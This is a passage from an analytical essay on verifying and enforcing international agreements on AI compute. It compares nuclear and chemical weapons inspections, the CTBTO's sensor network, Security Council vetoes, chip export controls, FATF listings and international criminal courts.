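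The one-way rule also had a drawback, since an informant who never learns whether a tip was any good has less reason to send another. UNMOVIC admits that the rule may have discouraged some governments from sharing information, though it could not tell how much they held back. The Institute for Science and International Security argued at the time that inspectors should share their findings under controlled conditions. If a government learned that a defector's story was false, it could discount that person's next story and send the inspectors something better. This is a good argument about accuracy but a less convincing one about independence, because a government could also use a report that a bunker contains working missile parts to plan an air strike.

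UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, at 411 sites, 88 of them new to UN inspectors. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix, who by then chaired UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that intelligence had been useful and had in one case led inspectors to documents. Other tips led to sites with nothing banned in them. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* mentions allegations that governments had not shared everything the inspectors could have acted on. UNMOVIC's reforms had made its staff more independent, but governments still chose which tips to send.

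### A true but selective tip-off

Suppose State A's intelligence agency knows about six undeclared training runs, three in a rival, State B, and three in an ally, State C. It gives the oversight body the locations of only the three in B, along with copies of the chip invoices. The body's staff compare the invoices with customs records, buy satellite images and send inspectors, and they confirm that all three runs are real.

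The body then reports three breaches in B and none in C. The evidence is sound and the inspectors have behaved properly, but State A has in effect chosen which country to expose. B can fairly call the result one-sided, though A would be right to reply that B committed the breaches.

A state that supplies information can also choose when to release it. On 30 April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israeli agents had taken a secret archive on nuclear weapons work from Iran. Maslov and Ustinov point out that this was a few days before the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran. Israel gave the documents to the IAEA, and in September Netanyahu publicly accused the agency of doing nothing with them. Its head, Yukiya Amano, replied that it took no information at face value. In 2020 the agency asked to visit two undeclared sites in Iran, without saying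 that the archive had led it there. Iran called the material fabricated. In June the board called on Iran to grant access, in its first vote on a safeguards question for almost ten years. Russia and China voted against.

The documents could be genuine and the suspicions about the sites justified, even though Israel has an interest in the matter. But Israel accepts inspections only of certain items, so Iran could not have used a stolen Israeli archive to prompt similar inspections in Israel. A state could likewise give an AI body tips about other states' data centres while keeping its own closed to that body.

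The body could adjust for an informant's habits when it hears nothing. Suppose A's agency would detect 60% of undeclared runs in either country, report every one it found in B and none in C, and never send a false tip. Before the year begins, the body thinks there is a 50% chance of an undeclared run in each country. If a year passes without a tip, the chance should change as follows:

- State B: (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = about 29%
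- State C: (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 50%

A's silence is therefore mildly reassuring about its rival but is no evidence about its ally, C. If the body treated the absence of tips as equally good news about both, it would judge C too favorably. To correct for this, the staff would need to know how selective A was, and even then they would not know where to look in C.

### What corroboration can and cannot correct

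The IAEA responds to such worries by checking tips against other evidence before acting on them. This can work very well against false information. Before the 2003 war, documents circulated that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium. BASIC (2018), a London research group, recounts that the UN's chief nuclear inspector told the Security Council that the documents were forged. It adds that the CIA had helped the story persist by failing to pass on the details of what it knew. The inspectors had no way to check information that the CIA had kept to itself.

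The same limit applies to the six training runs. If A had added two false tips about B, corroboration would probably have removed them, leaving the body with three true findings against B and none against C. That would be more accurate than five findings against B, but the report would still omit C's runs.

Corroborating selective tips may even make them more useful to the informant. Few governments would take A's word about its rival, but many would accept the same accusation from an international body that had checked it. Checking also takes time that staff could spend on the countries A prefers not to mention. If the body has twelve discretionary inspections and each tip needs two, A's three tips use up half of them.

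In AI, the supporting evidence might not be very independent either. If an American agency sent a tip, the body might check it against American cloud records, American export licences and images from an American satellite company. This evidence could be accurate and might well expose a false tip, but the US government would still have some control over all of it, including whether similar evidence about a friendly country reached the body.

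Rival informants could fill some of the gaps, since B's agency would be glad to report the runs in C. This is probably the best reply to the worry about selection. But it works only to the extent that the agencies are equally capable, and B's may find far fewer runs than A's. Countries without large intelligence services could contribute little, and a country that nobody regarded as a rival might escape attention.

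Maslov and Ustinov support a Russian proposal that the IAEA should use outside information only if its staff are ready to defend it in open discussion with member states. This would give the accused state a better chance to expose a forgery. Western governments have dismissed the proposal as micromanagement, and Carnegie and Carson's findings suggest that it would make informants more reluctant to share. It also would not solve the problem of selective sharing, because members would discuss only the tips that someone had chosen to send.

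### The nuclear test ban's shared sensors

If the body had its own sensors in every country, it would need fewer tips. A useful precedent is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO)'s network of roughly 300 stations around the world, which monitor for nuclear tests by detecting shock waves or sampling the air for radioactive particles. All signatories can see the data, so an informant can't send them only the parts that embarrass a rival. But the countries that host the stations also operate them, according to The Fiji Times.

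On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile-testing site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people. Outside analysts believed Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Starting two days later, some of Russia's radiation stations stopped sending data to the CTBTO. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that only two of the seven stations were transmitting by 13 August and two more had resumed by 20 August.

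Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues". The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, said that two stations were sending their missing data and praised Russia's "excellent cooperation", according to the Stimson Center. William Tobey, a former American nuclear security official, called the timing "at least an odd coincidence". Anne Pellegrino, an analyst at a research centre in California, told DW that the stations had probably kept recording and that Russia seemed to have withheld the results. None of this proves that Russia cut the connection deliberately. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending the data was "strictly voluntary" and that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development.

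Russia could not have hidden the explosion itself. The CTBTO announced that four stations had detected an event that coincided with it, according to *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors ‘Went Silent’ Following Rocket Explosion* (The Moscow Times, 2019). The radiation stations mattered because particles in the air could have helped to show what kind of weapon had exploded.

Stations outside a suspect's territory can also help other governments check an accusation. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. The American claim relied on a station in Kazakhstan that belongs to the shared network, so the CTBTO had the same recording, which showed two very small tremors 12 seconds apart. The CTBTO (2026) said that its network could identify tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that these tremors were far below that.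 Its head had already said that the network "did not detect any event consistent with" a nuclear weapon test, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). The shared data did not rule out a very small test, but other governments did not have to rely on Washington's description of the data.

An AI body would have no equivalent of the station in Kazakhstan, because a sensor in a neighbouring country can detect shock waves and radioactive particles but would pick up nothing useful from a training run. The sensors would have to sit inside the data centres. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests power meters and monitors of the traffic between chips, which could send readings remotely and detect tampering but could not show what the chips were computing. If the host disconnected them, the body would know that the readings had stopped but not whether the cause was a fault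 or a secret run. A gap like the one after Nyonoksa could conceal several days of training.

The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put special monitoring hardware in data centres and send sensitive calculations to a separate centre that all the parties had checked. The UN board, however, reports wide disagreement about building verification into AI hardware, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

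Someone would also have to build the sensors. The board recommends that several countries examine the hardware and software for hidden "backdoors", a kind of check that UNSCOM's relay stations needed. A host government aware of what happened in Iraq would want to take the equipment apart before installing it. The body would then need a way to check that the host had not altered it.

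## Enforcement when only states can impose penalties

Suppose the sensors work, nobody has tampered with them, and the inspectors prove that a developer has hidden a training run. The developer has still lost nothing. The body's staff can find a breach, but member states usually decide whether to declare it, and only governments can halt the run, fine the company or block its next shipment of chips. The nuclear and chemical agencies divide the work in much the same way:

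| Step | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a breach | Inspectors, who report to the director general | The secretariat's investigators |
| Declaring it | The 35-member board, by vote | The executive council or the conference of all members, by vote |
| Imposing a cost within the organisation | The board can cut off assistance; the general conference can suspend membership rights | The conference can suspend membership rights |
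| Imposing a cost outside it | The Security Council, unless a permanent member vetoes it, or states acting on their own | The Security Council, with the same veto, or states acting on their own |

### The IAEA and the Security Council

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the director general, who must pass the report to the board. The board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state doesn't respond in a reasonable time, the board can withdraw the agency's assistance. The general conference can also suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. Losing assistance may hurt a country that relies on it, but has little effect on one that receives none.

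The IAEA's board has a lot of freedom in deciding when to declare a state non-compliant. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, lists six states it had reported by then: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Carlson finds it surprising that "non-compliance" still has no accepted definition. The board can report a state without proof that it has diverted nuclear material if the agency cannot verify that no diversion has occurred. Carlson considers this realistic, because inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished weapon, but warns that inconsistent decisions could damage the system's credibility. An AI council with the same freedom could, without breaking any rule, excuse one state for conduct it condemned in another.

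Governments can also choose when to act. The IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, but its resolution put off the required report to the Security Council (UK government, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran resolution to the IAEA Board of Governors*, 2025). A year later, the board regretted that Iran had still not remedied the breach (IAEA, 2026). It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The delay of almost fifteen months may have been sensible diplomacy, since a threat can be more useful before it is carried out, but the inspectors had no say in it.

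Murphy adds that the Council was unlikely to take concrete action because Iran's allies Russia and China are permanent members. Any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Eight days after the board's vote, Russia and China vetoed a related proposal.

UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, after France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the "snapback" provision of the 2015 nuclear deal. The provision restored sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. But extending the mandate of the expert panel meant to monitor the sanctions required an ordinary resolution. Eleven members voted for it, Russia and China vetoed it, and Somalia and Pakistan abstained, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The panel had existed for a year without any members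 because the secretary-general's nominees were never approved.

The American deputy ambassador said the experts would have exposed banned dealings between Iran and its partners. China's delegate blamed the United States for leaving the nuclear deal and for striking Iran twice during negotiations, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports. Both complaints could be fair. The sanctions remain in force, and one option is for France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States to monitor them together, as happened after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of North Korea in 2024. Those four governments also sponsored the September resolution against Iran, and the United States has been at war with Iran this year. The veto may therefore make the monitoring less neutral.

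Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto in the Security Council. It can ask the permanent members to explain a veto but cannot override it.

The veto would be a larger obstacle for an AI body than it has been for the IAEA, because the United States and China both have one and most of the world's AI compute is in those two countries. Referral to the Council could lead to a penalty for a smaller host state if none of the five permanent members protected it, but could never lead to one for the United States or China.

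### The OPCW and Syria

The OPCW can impose one penalty that no single state can veto, the loss of voting rights. DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* reports that investigators repeatedly concluded that Syrian government forces had used the nerve agent sarin and chlorine barrel bombs between 2015 and 2018, in attacks that they said killed or injured thousands. In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council set Syria a deadline to address concerns about its declarations. Syria missed the deadline, and the OPCW stripped it of its voting rights.

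In April 2021 the conference of all OPCW members adopted *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), a decision that suspended some of Syria's rights. Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the executive council or hold any office, according to Diplomat Magazine. The OPCW had never done this to a member before (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021).

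Eighty-seven states voted in favour, 15 voted against and 34 abstained. Abstentions did not count towards the two-thirds majority, so the decision passed with 85%, although only 64% of the states taking part had supported it. It would have failed if all the abstainers had voted against it. The Russian Federation (2021) called it "truly a black day" in the organisation's history and said it was ashamed of what had happened at the conference, but could not stop the decision.

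Losing these rights probably did Syria little harm. According to Syria Direct, the OPCW cannot expel a member. It can recommend that other states take collective measures and, in especially grave cases, bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, where Russia and China could veto any sanctions. The OPCW could therefore impose a mild penalty over Russia's objections, but UN sanctions needed Russia's consent.

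The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). President Bashar Assad had fallen from power in 2024, and the new government had opened undeclared sites to inspectors. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that dozens of chemical bombs and rockets had turned up by May. More than three years of suspension under Assad had not produced this openness, so the change of government explains most of it. The penalty may still have helped a little, because the new government wanted its voting rights back.

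### When an ally blocks the penalty

A state need not be a permanent member of the Security Council to escape punishment if it has a friend who is. Suppose a breach is worth 10 to the state that commits it, the body has a 50% chance of detecting it, and the penalty costs 30. Then:

- expected cost = chance of detection × chance that the penalty goes ahead × size of the penalty

Without an ally, the expected penalty for the breach is 0.5 × 1 × 30 = 15, which is more than the gain. If an ally blocks the penalty half the time, the expected penalty falls below the gain, to 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 7.5.

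| | Chance of detection | Chance that the penalty goes ahead | Expected cost | Gain or loss from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ally | 50% | 100% | 15 | −5 |
| Ally blocks a third of penalties | 50% | 67% | 10 | 0 |
| Ally blocks half | 50% | 50% | 7.5 | +2.5 |
| Ally blocks all | 50% | 0% | 0 | +10 |
| No ally, but the state admits few inspectors | 20% | 100% | 6 | +4 |

Breaching the rules is worthwhile for a state if its ally blocks more than a third of penalties. A state without an ally can get a similar result by keeping inspectors out, and a state that has an ally and also keeps inspectors out faces an expected penalty of only 3.

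The body could try to compensate with a heavier penalty. If the ally blocks half the time, any penalty above 40 makes the breach unprofitable again. But the same penalty would apply to everyone, so a state without an ally would face an expected loss of more than 20, while the protected state would face just over 10. If the ally always blocks, no penalty would make the breach unprofitable.

The example overstates how well the body can deter breaches, because it treats the ally's help as random, with even odds. Governments often know in advance which disputes their allies will support them in. If a state could tell which half of its breaches its ally would protect it over, it could commit only those and expect no penalty.

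A public finding may hurt a state even when no penalty follows, for example by making foreign customers wary. If publicity alone causes the protected state a loss of 6, it adds 0.5 × 6 = 3 to the expected loss, bringing the total to 10.5, just enough to deter the breach. This is a reason to let the staff publish findings without a vote.

### Jurisdictional certification

Designers of AI agreements have mostly looked for penalties that do not need the Security Council. Some technical work, such as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) on tracking and inspecting chips, does not cover the institution that would penalise violations. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose letting an international network of national AI safety institutes pause development if the risks are unacceptable. The network would order the pause, but the developer's own government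 would still have to enforce it.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would use trade. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, and it would work as follows:

1. Governments, with advice from companies and outside experts, agree on minimum safety standards.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law. It might require licences for training runs above 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that carry them out, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
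3. The organisation's staff check whether the state has adopted the rules and can enforce them. They inspect companies directly only if the state asks.
4. The organisation grants, refuses or withdraws the state's certificate.
5. Other states ban imports of products that use AI from uncertified countries, and may also stop selling them chips.

Steps 2 and 3 need the host state's cooperation. Step 5 needs states with large markets (today, mainly the United States, the European Union and China) to take part. The export ban can work only if the countries that supply chips and chip-making machines also join it.

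International bodies for aviation and shipping already work roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national air-safety regulators and publishes the results, but it can't ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from American airports if that country's oversight falls short of the international standards. In shipping, ports can detain or turn away vessels from countries that fail to meet the rules.

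Punishing a violator is usually left to whichever states will accept the losses it brings them, so Trager and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which a state keeps its own certificate only if it enacts the trade bans. Penalties would then be the default, and a government that wanted to protect a friendly state would risk its own access to markets. In the worked example, this would make blocking less likely. Trager and colleagues admit that the stronger version would be harder to launch, and that if a key state left, others might follow until the arrangement collapsed.

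Because the certificate covers a whole country, withdrawing the American one over a single developer would require every member to ban products that use American AI, including those its own hospitals and banks relied on. The organisation's staff would know this when they wrote their report, and might be tempted to find the American regulator adequate. If nobody used a country's AI, they would have much less reason to hesitate to fault its regulator.

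The aviation comparison also makes the proposal look stronger than it is, for two reasons that Trager and colleagues acknowledge. The permanent members of the Security Council have similar interests in air safety but different ones in AI, and software is much harder to stop at a border than an aircraft.

### The secure chips agreement

Belfield's plan relies on chips, which are easier to stop. His Secure Chips Agreement would grow out of existing export controls:

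1. Manufacturers give each advanced chip a unique identity, and sellers report every transfer to a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start with: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Auditors make random checks. If a chip has gone missing, the last recorded holder is responsible.
3. Participating states require security features on the chips. One would estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a signal.
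4. The international agency decides whether each importing state complies with its safeguards.
5. Participating states stop exporting large quantities of the best chips to any state that does not comply. They can resume if it later does.

The last step needs the cooperation of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control the main stages of production. With only five governments involved, agreement is easier, but any one of them could leave a gap by refusing.

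A chip embargo takes effect slowly because the chips a state already has keep working, so a training run that prompted the penalty could finish on schedule. Belfield answers that advanced chips go out of date within years or even months, so a state that cannot buy new ones will fall behind. That may deter a government with long-term ambitions but not one that needs only a single dangerous model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a faster penalty, in which chips would deactivate themselves after exceeding a limit on computation. If the oversight body controlled the limit, it might impose a penalty without asking a government each time, but the supplier states would first have to require such chips and accept them in their own data centres.

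Smuggling would weaken the embargo. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case against a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about eight months. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes demand into unmonitored channels. An embargo could also make it harder for the body to inspect the state it was punishing, because a government that can no longer buy chips legally has less reason to keep admitting inspectors.

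Belfield's plan depends on each supplier choosing to stop sales. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, members could sell AI chips only with the authorisation of an international body, which would normally refuse sales to non-members. But the rule would bind suppliers only while they remain members. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that shared export controls seem hard to protect against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

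### Conditions set by importing states

A government with a large market can set its own conditions without a certificate, a chip embargo or a vote by other states. It writes safety rules for AI products, tests the products or asks for evidence that they comply, and bars those that fail. Trager and colleagues cite the European Union's privacy law, which influenced government rules in at least 120 countries because companies wanted to keep their European customers.

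The European Union already makes access to its market conditional on compliance with its AI Act. Japan and India could set similar conditions, though neither could threaten companies with as large a loss on its own. The United States and China also have big markets, but they would be judging their own companies' competitors.

| Design | Penalty | States whose action it needs | Who could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
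| Jurisdictional certification | Loss of trade in AI products, and possibly of chip supplies | Large importers, chip suppliers and the host state's regulator | A country whose AI products others cannot do without |
| Secure chips agreement | Loss of new advanced chips | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | The suppliers, and any state that can smuggle chips or make its own |
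| Importers' conditions | Loss of customers | The European Union or another large market | A developer that does not sell the model there |

Conditions set by importing countries can reach American companies. But each country would judge for itself, so one model could pass in Tokyo and fail in Brussels. A developer could also keep its most dangerous model for its own use and have no sales to lose. Trager and colleagues add that separate national checks might make an international certificate less valuable. A government that supported both systems might find that each weakened the other.

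Trager and colleagues cite a study of international treaties which found that those with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. But governments may agree to such provisions mainly when they already intend to comply, which would make the provisions look more effective than they are.

### Can a chip penalty be neutral?

The five suppliers could stop chip deliveries to a small importing country if the body found an undeclared run there, but the same rule would require the United States to cut off its own companies for an identical run in Texas. Belfield accepts that critics may call the agreement an unfair division between states, as they do the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He replies that export controls already exist and that the agreement would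 at least give excluded states a way back in. That makes the agreement fairer than the controls he described in 2024, but it doesn't make the penalty apply to the suppliers.

The supplier countries depend on one another. American companies need Taiwan's chip factories, which need Dutch machines. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle refuse to supply an American company that had broken the rules. In practice, both have close ties to the United States, and Taiwan relies on American support against China. Neither government seems likely to enforce an AI treaty against the United States over one training run.

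Rivals could also restrain a powerful state by withdrawing their own cooperation. If the United States broke a limit on training, China could stop observing that limit too. Suppose the United States would lose 30 units of value as a result. With a 50% chance of detection, its expected loss would be 15, the same as for a small importer facing a chip embargo. Two states can therefore face equal expected losses for the same breach even if the penalties differ in kind, which is arguably all that neutrality requires.

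China's threat to withdraw works only if it is believable. China would have to be able to train competitive models, and to care enough about the breach to give up whatever it gained from the agreement. It would also lose the right to inspect American data centres just after discovering a reason to inspect them. Faced with a small breach, it might prefer to complain and stay in. If it did withdraw, neither country would be restrained, the treaty would be damaged, and the training run that caused the breach would still be going. The United States and Russia ended up in a similar position under New START, when each shut out the other's inspectors.

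Smaller states cannot make that threat. If an American breach harmed Kenya, Kenya could leave the treaty, but that would barely affect the United States. The two leading powers might therefore treat each other with some care because each could harm the other, while all other states faced penalties they could not return.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), set up by the G7 in 1989 to fight money laundering, has put pressure on countries for decades without a treaty or a Security Council vote. Its members review one another's laws and check whether the authorities enforce them. As Trager and colleagues describe, the reviewers judge effectiveness against 11 outcomes, and the FATF places countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. An AI body could copy the checks on enforcement, since a good AI law is of little use if the regulator has no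 staff who can test a model.

The Financial Action Task Force's lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering work largely through banks. A bank expects more checks and risk when it deals with customers in a listed country, so it may charge them more or refuse their business without a government ordering it to in each case. This pressure can influence even a wealthy state. The United Arab Emirates spent two years on the grey list from 2022 and tightened its enforcement to get off it. Cloud companies and insurers might respond similarly to an AI list, which would make the body less reliant on governments to impose penalties.

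Governments still decide who goes on the lists. The FATF makes these decisions by consensus, so a member with allies in the group is hard to list. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but did not add Russia to either list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. The United States also stayed off the lists after receiving the lowest possible rating in 2016 for its rules on who really owns companies. Defenders of the FATF can fairly say that, under its rules, one bad rating is not enough for listing and that the United States did well in other areas, but the members who benefit from those rules also wrote them.

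An AI list could be more uneven than this. A bank in London loses little business if it stops dealing with a small country's banks, but a company that has built its products on an American model can't stop using it so easily. Even an honest listing of the United States might therefore change very little.

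## Courts that hold people in custody compared with oversight of chips and models

Blacklists, embargoes and the loss of voting rights punish a whole country, even when a single company broke the rules. An international criminal court prosecutes individuals. Pearce's *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* argues that anyone designing penalties for an AI treaty should study the International Criminal Court (ICC) as well as the nuclear and chemical agencies. A cap on compute would mostly bind companies and researchers, and Pearce considers the ICC the leading example of states enforcing international rules against anyone other than a state.

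Pearce would borrow the principle of complementarity. The preamble to the United Nations' *Statute of the International Criminal Court*, or Rome Statute, makes the court "complementary to national criminal jurisdictions", so the court leaves a case to any state that is genuinely dealing with it. An AI body could likewise leave breaches to national regulators and step in when they failed. Pearce also recommends the statute's rules on cooperation, because a data centre, its engineers and the company behind them may be in three different countries. Pearce argues that some international oversight would still be necessary to stop a company from breaking the rules in one country and profiting from the result in another.

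Pearce makes several large concessions. The ICC tries people, while AI rules would mainly concern corporations. The crimes it tries are arguably far worse than exceeding a training limit, and it attracts frequent criticism even for the job it was set up to do. Pearce also thinks states are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court. The court has no police, so it depends on states at least as much as nuclear inspectors do.

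### What the ICC needs from states at each stage

The court needs custody of a suspect before it can hold a trial. Article 89 of the Rome Statute lets it ask any state where the suspect may be to make the arrest and surrender the person, but only member states are obliged to comply. Evidence poses a similar problem. The Case Matrix Network, in a commentary on the statute, points out that every witness is outside the court's territory, whereas a national court faces this in only a minority of cases.

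| Stage | What the Rome Statute provides | Whose help the court needs |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | A national judge checks that the police have the right person and followed the proper process (Article 59) | The state where the suspect is |
| Surrender | Members hand the suspect over and allow transit through their territory (Article 89) | The same state, and any on the route |
| Detention | The court sits at The Hague (Article 3) | The Netherlands |
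| Trial | The accused must be present (Article 63) | States where witnesses and evidence are |
| Sentence | The court picks from states that have offered to take prisoners, and the chosen state may decline (Article 103) | A state with a prison place |
| Release | A foreign prisoner may go to a state that has to accept him or her, or to another that agrees (Article 107) | The prisoner's own country or a volunteer |

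Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, has been through most of these stages. He gave himself up in the Central African Republic in 2015, and the court convicted him of 61 crimes in 2021, according to GICJ, a human rights organisation in Geneva. Norway took him in 2023 to serve his sentence. Several countries have offered prison places, so another could have taken him instead, but only the authorities where he was could hand him over to the court. The court therefore depends most on states at the start, when it has nothing to offer in return.

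### Putin, Duterte and Kony

In March 2023 the ICC issued a warrant for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, over the alleged illegal deportation of Ukrainian children. In September 2024 he visited Mongolia, his first trip to a member state since the warrant (Asia News Network, *Mongolia failed to cooperate in Russian President Putin arrest*, 2024). Mongolia did not arrest him. Three days before he arrived, it had asked the court for consultations, according to the American Society of International Law. In October, judges ruled unanimously that Mongolia had broken its obligations and referred it to the assembly of member states (JURIST, *ICC finds Mongolia violated Rome Statute by failing to arrest Putin*, 2024). They also held that a head of state's immunity does not cancel a warrant. Mongolia then tried to have two of the judges removed, but the court's other judges unanimously refused (Brovko,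 *Mongolia asked the International Criminal Court to remove two judges*).

Mongolia said it did not arrest Putin because it depends on Russia for energy, according to Novyny.LIVE's *ICC rules on Mongolia's refusal to arrest Putin*. The court was relying on a state that itself relied on the suspect's country. An AI body could face the same problem if a small host state turned inspectors away from an American-owned data centre for fear of losing its supply of American chips.

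The ruling probably had little effect on Mongolia. South Africa faced no repercussions after it failed to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2015, according to the International Bar Association's *Ukraine-Russia*. The same article quotes a legal scholar who thinks the warrant deterred Putin from attending a summit in South Africa in 2023. A warrant can evidently restrict a suspect's travel even when nobody enforces it, though Putin could still go to a country he trusted not to arrest him.

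The Philippines, unlike Mongolia, surrendered a suspect, even though it had left the court in 2019. Its president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, had said that his government would not help with an investigation into killings during his predecessor's war on drugs. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested that predecessor, Rodrigo Duterte, and put him on a plane to The Hague the same day. By then his family's political alliance with the Marcos family had collapsed. The surrender suited the government, just as refusing to arrest a powerful neighbour's president had suited Mongolia, despite its clear duty as a member. Two cases can't prove a rule, but in both the governments' interests explain the outcome better than their legal duties do.

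Joseph Kony, the founder of the Lord's Resistance Army, has avoided arrest since 2005. JURIST's *ICC appeals judges approve first-ever 'in absentia' hearing* recounts that American special agents, UN soldiers and an African Union force all looked for him without success, so states' refusal to help isn't the main reason he remains free. In September 2025 the International Criminal Court held its first hearing on charges without the suspect present. FIDH's *Q&A* lists safeguards including defence lawyers for Kony, access to the evidence and time to prepare. In November the judges confirmed 39 charges of war crimes and crimes against humanity, according to ASIL. The trial can't begin until Kony is in custody.

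An AI body could copy the Kony hearing more easily than most of the court's work. It could appoint someone to argue an absent developer's side, test its own evidence in public and publish a finding. No rule would require the developer to attend before the body could say the company had broken a limit.

### Why only rebels faced charges over Uganda's war

Uganda's government referred the war in the north of the country to the ICC in December 2003. Human rights groups had accused both the Lord's Resistance Army and the Ugandan army of abuses. The court issued warrants in 2005 for Kony, Ongwen and three other rebel commanders, but has never charged a government soldier.

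The court's defenders have good answers. Uganda's referral mentioned only the rebels, but the prosecutor replied that he would consider crimes by anyone in the area. He said he had started with the rebels because their crimes were much graver, and they had certainly abducted and killed on a terrible scale. The court has no jurisdiction over events before July 2002, which excludes much of the war, including some of the worst allegations against the army. Complementarity is another defence, because Uganda had working courts that could try its soldiers but could not reach the rebels.

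Even if all of this is true, the government still had an unusual advantage. The investigators needed its permission to work in the north and its help to reach witnesses, and charging senior officers would have put that help at risk. An outsider cannot tell how much this influenced the prosecutor, because legitimate reasons and convenience both led to the same five names.

The court has since issued warrants for people from much more powerful countries, including Putin and, in 2024, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. That counts against the idea that dependence dictates whom it accuses. But every defendant it had tried before Duterte's arrest came from Africa, partly because African governments had referred several of the cases. The court can issue a warrant for anyone within its jurisdiction, but it can try only those someone hands over. Its more ambitious warrants have also made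 it powerful enemies. The United States has imposed sanctions on its staff, and in July 2026 the US secretary of state launched a campaign to "dismantle" it, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

### Rwanda and the release of Barayagwiza

The UN Security Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) in 1994 to try those responsible for that year's genocide. The tribunal sat in Arusha, Tanzania, but most of the witnesses and evidence were in Rwanda. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, which had won the war and ended the genocide, governed Rwanda.

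Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza was among the tribunal's leading suspects. Police in Cameroon arrested him in 1996, and he spent 19 months in prison there before reaching Arusha, where he waited another 96 days to see a judge. On 3 November 1999 the appeal judges unanimously dismissed the charges because of these delays and ordered his release, according to the ICTR's *Appeals Chamber orders release of accused Barayagwiza*. The order also barred the tribunal from charging him again. The judges blamed the prosecution for most of the delays, as did Human Rights Watch in *Prosecutorial Incompetence Frees Rwandan Genocide Suspect* (1999).

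Rwanda suspended its cooperation, and the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, asked the judges to reconsider. The ICTR's *Decision (Prosecutor’s Request for Review or Reconsideration)* (2000) records that she told them her ability to continue investigations and prosecutions depended on the Rwandan government. At the hearing, Rwanda's attorney general openly threatened further non-cooperation if the judges ruled against Rwanda's wishes. The judges replied in the decision that the tribunal's decisions were "based solely on justice and law" and that any non-cooperation would be a matter for the Security Council.

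They then reversed the release, relying on three new facts:

- Barayagwiza had learned the general nature of the accusations within 18 days of his arrest. The judges had previously thought it took 11 months.
- Cameroon had not been willing to transfer him before October 1997. Rwanda was pressing for him to go to Kigali instead, and Cameroon's president, who had an election coming, put off signing the order. American diplomats eventually persuaded Cameroon to act.
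- His own lawyer had agreed to postpone his first appearance, which reduced the unjustified part of the 96 days to 20.

The judges still found that the tribunal had violated his rights, but they now thought freeing him would be disproportionate. He would get money if acquitted and a shorter sentence if convicted. In 2003 the trial judges convicted him and sentenced him to 35 years instead of life.

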